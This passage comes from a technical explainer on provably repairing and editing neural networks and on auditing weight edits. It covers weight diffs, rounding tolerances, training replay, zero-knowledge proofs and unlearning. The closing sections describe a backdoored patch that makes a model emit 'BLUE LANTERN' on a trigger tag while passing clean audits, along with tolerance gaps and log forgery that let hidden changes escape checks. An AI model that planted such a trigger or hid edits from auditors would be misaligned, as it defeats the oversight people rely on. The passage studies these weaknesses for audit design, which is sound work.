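It returns −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repair should move the first output to between −1 and −0.8, and the second to between −0.2 and 0. Let p and q be the changes to the weight on x in the first and second neuron. Only the first neuron is active at 0.5, and both are active at 1.5, so the requirements are

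−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5p ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5p + 1.5q ≤ 0.

The first line requires p to be at least 0.6. With p = 0.6, the second requires q to be at least 1.13. These values give the smallest total change, and the outputs become exactly −0.8 and −0.2.

The same changes would fail in an ordinary network. The second neuron would compute ReLU(2.13x − 1), which is already positive at x = 0.5, so the output there would be −0.73 instead of −0.8. With two copies, the second neuron still switches on at x = 1, but the repaired network's output jumps there from −1.6 to −0.47.

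A repair can also cover a whole region of inputs. The output is linear between the points where neurons switch on or off, so it stays within a range on each linear piece if the output at both ends is within that range. To keep the output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5, the solver needs to check only 0.5, 1.5 and both sides of the switching point at 1. The smallest repair that works is p = −0.2.

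Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters. They aimed to correct its answers on 752 difficult images, most of which it had misclassified. The solver found a repair in seven of the ten layers they tried, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on one. The least damaging repair lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 points. Fine-tuning also corrected all 752 images but lowered accuracy by 13.4 to 15.4 points.

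Another experiment was less favourable to the repair method. For each of 100 handwritten digits, the network had to recognise the digit correctly at every stage as fog covered it. Repairing either of two layers guaranteed this. It also raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 43 to 46 points and lowered accuracy on clear ones by 2 to 6. Fine-tuning gained 60 points on foggy digits and lost 3 on clear ones with one choice of settings, but gained 38 and lost 31 with another. Neither fine-tuning run guaranteed anything about the stages between its training images.

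The number of linear pieces limits how large a region the method can handle. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs, the researchers repaired two-dimensional slices of the region they cared about, because existing techniques could not compute the linear pieces in five dimensions.

### Larger networks

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, a method that doesn't need the second copy of the network. It adds inequalities that fix whether each neuron is on or off for the listed inputs. To repair a region, it needs a list of the region's corners. A box around a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 2^3072 corners, which is too many to list, so the method can't be used for many useful claims.

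*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) solves this problem with bound propagation. Its method, PREPARED, computes bounds on the output while the new weights are still unknown. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(wx) with w = 2, and its output must not exceed 3 for any x between 1 and 2. The largest value of wx is always either w or 2w, so it is enough to require that both are at most 3. These requirements are linear inequalities, and the smallest change that satisfies them lowers w to 1.5. In later layers, the inputs also depend on unknown weights, so multiplying them by more unknown weights would make the problem nonlinear. PREPARED therefore changes only the biases there. It can also restrict the edit to the last few layers, which keeps the linear program small.

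No efficient method for this general problem existed, so Tao and Thakur also built alternatives that train a network until a verifier confirms the claim. They compared the methods on an image classifier with 51.9 million parameters. The claim was that the classifier labels 50 foggy images correctly, even if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range.

| Method | Images proved | Accuracy on ordinary images | Similar foggy images correct | Time |
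|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 of 50 | 28.9% | – | – |
| Training with DL2 | 47 of 50 | 22.8% | 190 of 200 | 4 h (limit) |
| Training with SABR | 50 of 50 | 20.2% | 192 of 200 | 230 s |
| Training with STAPS | 50 of 50 | 20.8% | 191 of 200 | 112 s |
| APRNN | 12 of 50 | 28.8% | 115 of 200 | 417 s |
| PREPARED | 50 of 50 | 28.2% | 149 of 200 | 663 s |

Gradient training can therefore also yield a proof. Two of the training methods obtained proofs for all 50 images faster than PREPARED did, and their corrections carried over better to similar images. But they lowered ordinary accuracy by 8 to 9 points, while PREPARED lowered it by less than one point.

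PREPARED had a clearer advantage on 423 problems from a verification competition, each involving a network that violated a single stated property. It solved all of them in at most 45 seconds each, while training with DL2 and a verifier solved 185 within ten minutes each. The competition provides no accuracy data, so these results don't show how the edits affected the networks' accuracy.

Tao and Thakur also edited a 12-layer version of BERT that classifies the sentiment of sentences. They raised the number of sentences with a proof of robustness from 60 to all 66 for noise of 0.0001, and from 24 to all 26 for noise of 0.0005.

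*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs text classifiers by changing the layer just before the final one. The method repeatedly approximates the network as linear in the weights and solves for a small update that corrects some listed inputs and preserves the answers to others. It then checks both sets on the real network. It also gives each corrected input a certified radius, but that radius applies to the vector entering the edited layer, which a reworded sentence could move by any amount.

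Tao and Thakur's *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves a different kind of claim for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, language models with more than a billion parameters. Its edits constrain how much each word of a sentence contributes to the model's answer, according to a standard gradient-based measure. The edits met every constraint on 100 or 200 sentences, while fine-tuning met between 30% and 67% of the constraints. The guarantee covers only those sentences, and it applies to the measured contributions of the words, not to the answers themselves.

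### Measured bounds on listed prompts

The certificates from *BlockCert* also cover language models of this size, but they record measurements on a finite set of prompts. One example edit shrinks the output of a single MLP in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model, to 33% of its original size. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 0 to 3 out of 12, according to a keyword check, and the model still answered all 12 harmless requests. The edit changed the edited block's output by at most 4.26 on the recorded inputs, and the model's final internal vector by at most 42.23.

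*BlockCert* also includes a computer-checked theorem that extends bounds on single blocks to the whole model. Each block has a factor by which it can enlarge an error in its input at most, and the theorem multiplies the bound on one block's error by the factors of all later blocks. For the TinyLlama blocks that the paper analyses, the proved factors are between about 160,000 and 600,000. Six blocks follow the edited one. If each had a factor of 100,000, the theorem would limit the final change to about 4 × 10^30, compared with the measured 42.23. With such large factors, the theorem gives no useful limit for prompts outside the recorded set.

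### Edits that cannot change the predicted token

Edits to the last layer, the output head, avoid this problem because no later layer can enlarge their effects. The output head has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies each row by the model's final internal vector to score that token, and the model predicts the token with the highest score. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) prove that whole families of edits to this layer leave the prediction unchanged in quantized models, whose weights can take only a few values.

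Suppose every weight in the head is 1 or −1, and the winning token's score is 3 points above its closest rival's. Flipping the sign of one weight changes it by 2, so if its input never exceeds 0.4 in size, the token's score changes by at most 0.8. Flipping one weight in each of the two tokens' rows can therefore narrow the gap by at most 1.6, which preserves the prediction. Two flips in each row could narrow it by 3.2, which is enough to change the prediction. The theorem applies this calculation to every rival token and every context in a stated set. If the possible change is always smaller than the gap, no combination of the permitted edits changes any prediction in that set.

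For a version of GPT-2 with a head of this kind, Eamaz and Soltanalian found 50,623 weights whose signs can change in any combination. All 2^50,623 resulting models predict the same next token as the original in each of 23,735 contexts. The guarantee depends on the rest of the model staying fixed. When the researchers stored the model's record of earlier tokens at lower precision, which changes the inputs to the head, some of the permitted edits became unsafe. Only 38,783 of the weights remained safe to change at all five precision settings.

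For larger models, the researchers used a statistical guarantee for new text. On OLMoE-1B-7B, they chose 27,550 weights and checked 8,192 new passages. The permitted edits could change a required prediction in 4 passages in one setting and 6 in the other. So, with about 98% confidence, the probability that at least one permitted combination of edits changes a prediction on new text from the same source is at most 0.22% in the first setting and 0.26% in the second. For SmolLM2-1.7B, with 21,874 weights, the limits were 0.12% and 0.29%.

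These certificates prove only that a model's predictions stay the same. An edit that makes a model refuse lock-picking questions has to change its predictions on those questions, so it can't belong to a family of edits that preserves them. The certificates are more useful after a safety edit, when a developer could include the model's refusals among the stated contexts and prove that later pruning of the output head, or faults in its stored weights, won't change those predictions.

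## What can an outside auditor check?

Developers can say exactly how they changed a language model's weights, and an outside auditor can check that. A certificate of behaviour requires an exact claim about what the model does, which developers can rarely make.

If a developer says they used ROME's formula to change one matrix, and hands over the key, the target value and the covariance matrix C, an auditor can make five checks.

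| Check | What the auditor needs | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Compare file hashes | Both sets of weights | These are the files that the developer declared |
| Subtract the old weights from the new | Both sets of weights | Only the declared matrix changed |
| Compute the update's rank and size | The matrix before and after | The update has the declared form and can move the layer's output only so far |
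| Recompute the update | The key, target, C and settings | The update contains only what the declared inputs put there |
| Multiply the update by protected keys | The original model and a list of prompts | The edit moves the layer's output on those prompts by a known amount |

Query access isn't enough for any of these checks, partly because different weights can compute the same function.

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Matching hashes don't show that the company runs the same file for its users.

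Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones gives exactly zero wherever a weight was untouched. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026), for example, studies a published repair to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. The repair covers 64 columns in each of two matrices, a total of 131,072 weights. Of these, 130,188 differ from the original. The other 884 presumably changed by too little to survive rounding.

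To recompute the update, the auditor first runs the declared prompts through the original model and confirms that they produce the declared key k\*. The auditor doesn't need to invert C, because ROME's update is the only Δ for which Δk\* = R and every row of ΔC is a multiple of the key. In the two-dimensional example with C = diag(9, 1), ΔC has the rows (−0.53, −0.71) and (0.18, 0.24), both multiples of the key (0.6, 0.8). For MEMIT, the auditor checks that Δ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) equals RK₁ᵀ. If the edit covers several layers, the auditor has to apply the updates to the lower layers before computing the keys for the higher ones.

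The same algebra can expose private information. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) recover edited subjects and prompts from the weight update.

An auditor who recomputes the edit takes the target value as given. The developer found that value by gradient search, which the auditor can repeat only with the same settings and random seed. Repeating the search shows where the value came from, but not all its effects in later layers.

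For the leakage check, the auditor should choose some of the prompts after the developer has finalized the weights. Otherwise the developer could protect exactly the keys that the auditor will test.

### How rounding sets the tolerance

Computers store weights with limited precision, so even an update made honestly won't match its formula exactly. Between 1 and 2, the numbers a format can represent are about 0.0000001 apart in 32-bit format, 0.0078 apart in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and 0.125 apart in a common 8-bit format.

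Suppose every entry of a 2 × 2 matrix is 1, and an edit adds the rank-one update with rows (0.010, 0.020) and (0.020, 0.040). After rounding to BF16, the stored weights differ from the old ones by a matrix with rows (0.0078, 0.0234) and (0.0234, 0.0391). This difference has rank two, with singular values 0.052 and 0.005.

The auditor can calculate whether rounding could explain the second singular value, 0.005. Rounding changes each of the four entries by at most half a step, or 0.0039, so the error matrix has a spectral norm of at most 0.0078. Rounding therefore can't raise the second singular value of a rank-one update above 0.0078. Since 0.005 is below that limit, the stored update is consistent with the declaration.

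Rounding also breaks exact preservation. The original update maps the key (2, −1) to zero, but the stored, rounded update changes that key's value by 0.011. A null-space edit can therefore slightly change values it was meant to preserve, even if its null space was exact.

The rank check can miss larger hidden changes in larger matrices. In Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit changes matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers. If all the weights in such a matrix lie between 0.016 and 0.031, random rounding errors would have a spectral norm of about 0.006, but the guaranteed upper limit is 0.47. An auditor who wants certainty would therefore have to accept a second, undeclared update with a norm of nearly 0.47 as possible rounding error.

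For a stricter check, the auditor recomputes the update, adds it to the old weights, rounds the result in the same way and compares every entry with the file. If all entries match, the file contains no undeclared change to that matrix. A mismatch of one rounding step may be due to rounding alone if the exact value lies almost halfway between two steps.

Small differences also arise because hardware adds numbers in different orders. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiply the same two four-number vectors on two NVIDIA GPUs and get 0 on one and 0.0020 on the other. Their software reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor if the auditor knows which GPU the developer used. It matched the GPU results in every test on three generations of NVIDIA hardware. An auditor could use it to recompute keys without a tolerance for that step, but solving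 for the update also involves other operations.

Quantisation to fewer bits can erase an edit. In the 8-bit format, the largest change in the example (0.040) is less than half a step, so all four weights would round back to 1. The auditor should therefore check the version the developer deploys.

### Auditing a fine-tune

Most of these checks work equally well for fine-tuning. The auditor can confirm that a LoRA changed only the declared matrices and that each update has at most the declared rank. If the developer trained with a projector, the auditor can multiply the update by the protected keys to measure the leakage, without knowing anything about the training run.

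Recomputation is the exception for fine-tuning, because there is no formula to check the update against. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that two honest runs from different random starting points reach different but equally valid weights. Short stretches of training are easier to check. If the developer has committed to a starting state and a sequence of training batches, an auditor can repeat a few steps and should get the same result apart from floating-point noise.

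*OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay across different accelerators as difficult in optimised training. It compares gradients instead, and allows for the differences between machines that arise even in honest training. Any such tolerance gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat undetected.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) prevented the noise by fixing the order of every addition and every training example while training a 1.6-billion-parameter language model from scratch. Anyone can replay a step on a single ordinary machine and compare the result with the published run bit for bit. The run took 27.8 days on 48 GPUs and hashed its state at every step. Optimised software on the same hardware would have processed nearly seven times as many tokens per second, or about five times as many if the run had skipped the hashing.

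No single machine could replay the whole run in a reasonable time, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. Sampling alone would be weak protection. If a developer tampered with one step out of 10,000, an auditor who replayed 100 random steps would have a 1% chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. Fine-tuning runs are usually much shorter, so an auditor with the data and suitable hardware might replay an entire run.

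### Proving a training run cryptographically

Replay requires the developer to share the weights and data. With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor can verify that a calculation is correct without seeing its private inputs. The developer needs a lot of computation to produce the proof, but the auditor can check it quickly.

Proving training steps takes less computation than it used to, but still a lot. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 system, Kaizen, that needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves LoRA steps for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs that can also be combined into one short proof for the whole run.

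The table shows the cost of each. "Commitment" is the time needed to bind the developer to the hidden numbers.

| System | What it proves | Proving | Commitment | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, 10 million parameters | One training step | 882 s | 218 s | 0.13 s |
| zkLoRA, Llama 3.2 3B | One LoRA step on one example | 122 s | 156 s | 1.9 s |
| zkLoRA, OPT 13B | One LoRA step on one example | 249 s | 554 s | 3.7 s |
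| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, rank 8 | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 16.8 s | – | 0.008 s |
| zkLLMPoT, 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | The finished model's score on 512 tokens | 41–59 s | 138–206 s | under 0.5 s |

At zkLoRA's rates, proving 1,000 training steps on OPT 13B would take more than nine days, with one training example per step. At the fastest rate in the table, proving 1,000 steps would take under five hours, and the auditor could check the final proof in about 0.18 seconds.

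In the zkLLMPoT system, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses the test prompts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. This doesn't require proving the training run, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on how long training took. For a safety audit, the score could measure the probability the model assigns to a refusal. The times in the table are sums of measurements of separate operations, not measurements of one complete proof, and the proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to integers. The developer can't fake the score, but the proof covers only the chosen prompts and gives no information about how the developer trained the model.

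Proving the last step of a closed-form edit should take much less computation than proving training, because checking an equation such as Δ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ takes only a few matrix multiplications. But proving the gradient search that finds the edit's targets would still mean proving steps like those in training.

### Why the final weights don't show how they arose

In the two-dimensional example, one gradient step and a least-squares formula gave the same update, so no test on the finished matrix could show which method the developer had used. This matters for claims about the model's history, such as "this model never used your data", but not for preservation claims.

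Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen training examples, for instance because a person has withdrawn consent. Some methods define success as reaching weights close to those that training without the examples would give. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that this definition fails because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

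Their argument relies on a training step using the average gradient of a small batch. Suppose two examples have gradients of 1 and 3, and two others both have gradients of 2. Both pairs average 2, so they produce the same step. If the owner of the example with gradient 3 asks for its removal, the developer can rewrite the training log to list the second pair instead. The log then shows a valid way to reach the current weights without that example, even though the developer hasn't changed the model.

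Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove it possible for ordinary minibatch training under realistic assumptions about the data, and demonstrate it on standard models and datasets. Logging every intermediate checkpoint doesn't prevent it. The auditor's tolerance makes forging easier, since the substitute batch only has to match to within the allowed error.

They conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the algorithm they ran. A developer can support such a claim by fixing the data and their order in advance. *SciCheck* has developers post the dataset, settings and procedure before training starts. If the run is also replayed exactly, a developer couldn't substitute other batches afterwards, though this helps only with runs that start after the details are posted.

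### What certified unlearning promises

Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data removes their influence completely, but it is expensive. Certified unlearning promises a result that is hard to distinguish from retraining. Let X be the model after unlearning and Y a model from a reference procedure that never used the data. Both are random, because the procedures involve random choices. The promise is that, for every set S of possible models,

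Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, a property that 10% of retrained models would have appears in between about 9% and 11% of unlearned ones. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) achieves such a guarantee by limiting the size of the weights and adding random noise, which hides the remaining traces of the data.

Certified unlearning differs from the other guarantees for edits in two ways. First, its guarantee describes the algorithm's results over many possible runs, so an auditor can't confirm it from one set of weights. Thudi and colleagues therefore say that even certified methods need a check that the developer ran the certified algorithm. Second, the guarantee covers the influence of particular examples, not a skill, so a model could perfectly unlearn one lock-picking manual and still explain lock-picking from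 others.

An auditor who can run the algorithm many times can try to refute the claimed guarantee. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, repeatedly train a model, unlearn a randomly chosen part of the data, and guess from the result which part it was. If the guesses are more accurate than the claimed ε allows, the true ε must be larger, but poor guesses don't prove that ε is small.

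One method that failed the audit is close to a closed-form edit. It takes a single step calculated from the gradient and curvature of the loss, then adds noise. Its proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. On an image classifier, the audit showed with 95% confidence that ε was at least 142.5, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10^62. This was the largest lower bound for any method tested, including those with no formal guarantee. Two certified methods that use many gradient steps and don't need convexity passed the audit.

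Certified unlearning is not yet practical for language models. According to *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), the existing guarantees don't transfer to models in which all the weights can change. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) finds that the uncertified methods developers use instead can give different results depending on the path of earlier training.

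### When the original weights are missing

An auditor may receive only the edited model, perhaps from someone who wants to hide the edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the weights can still reveal a lot about a single factual edit.

An edit can be traced by training part of the model to output the new answer when the model contains an edited matrix, using 600 edited matrices as examples. It can be reversed by removing the largest components of the edited matrix's singular value decomposition, because ROME's update tends to stand out in those components. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as the update, but in Llama 3 8B the update was spread over several components.

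The table shows results for ROME. The last two columns are for whichever number of removed components, up to 15, restored the most original answers.

| Model | New answer identified | Original answer restored | Edited answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 62.9% | about 26% |

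Tracing still succeeded in 87% to nearly 100% of cases for kinds of facts that were absent from the 600 examples. Reversal needs no information about the edit, and Youssef and colleagues report that the same decomposition can help tell edited matrices from unedited ones. They made the 600 tracing examples by editing the original model, so an auditor with no copy of it would need another source of examples.

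### What a clean audit can miss

The repair to Qwen3.5-0.8B shows how little some of these checks restrict an edit. A language model wrote the repair directly into the weights, changing 0.016% of them and raising accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from about 8% to about 50%. Someone who received the repair could confirm that it changed few weights and improved accuracy.

Mendoza-Smith built a second patch that changes only the same 130,188 weights. It keeps the improvement in maths but also makes the model begin its output with "BLUE LANTERN" when a particular tag appears in the prompt.

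| | Original model | Honest repair | Repair with hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 accuracy | 7.7% | 51.5% | 50.5% |
| GSM8K test problems solved | – | 892 of 1,319 | 905 of 1,319 |
| Phrase appears with the tag | – | 0% | 94.7% |
| Phrase appears without the tag | – | 0% | 0 of 283 prompts |

Subtracting the weights and running the maths benchmarks would therefore reveal nothing suspicious. The total change was 1.49 times as large as the honest repair, but a recipient with only one of the patches couldn't make that comparison.

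An auditor could find an undeclared addition to a closed-form edit by recomputing the edit, but this repair has no formula to recompute it from. Even if it had one, the auditor would still have to examine the declared inputs, because a list of thousands of keys and targets could include a pair for a secret trigger.

Mendoza-Smith presents the result as a proof that such patches can exist, for one model, one repair and one harmless phrase. Three more patches built with the same method behaved similarly. The study doesn't show how common such patches are, or whether an auditor could detect one from the weights or the model's internal activity.
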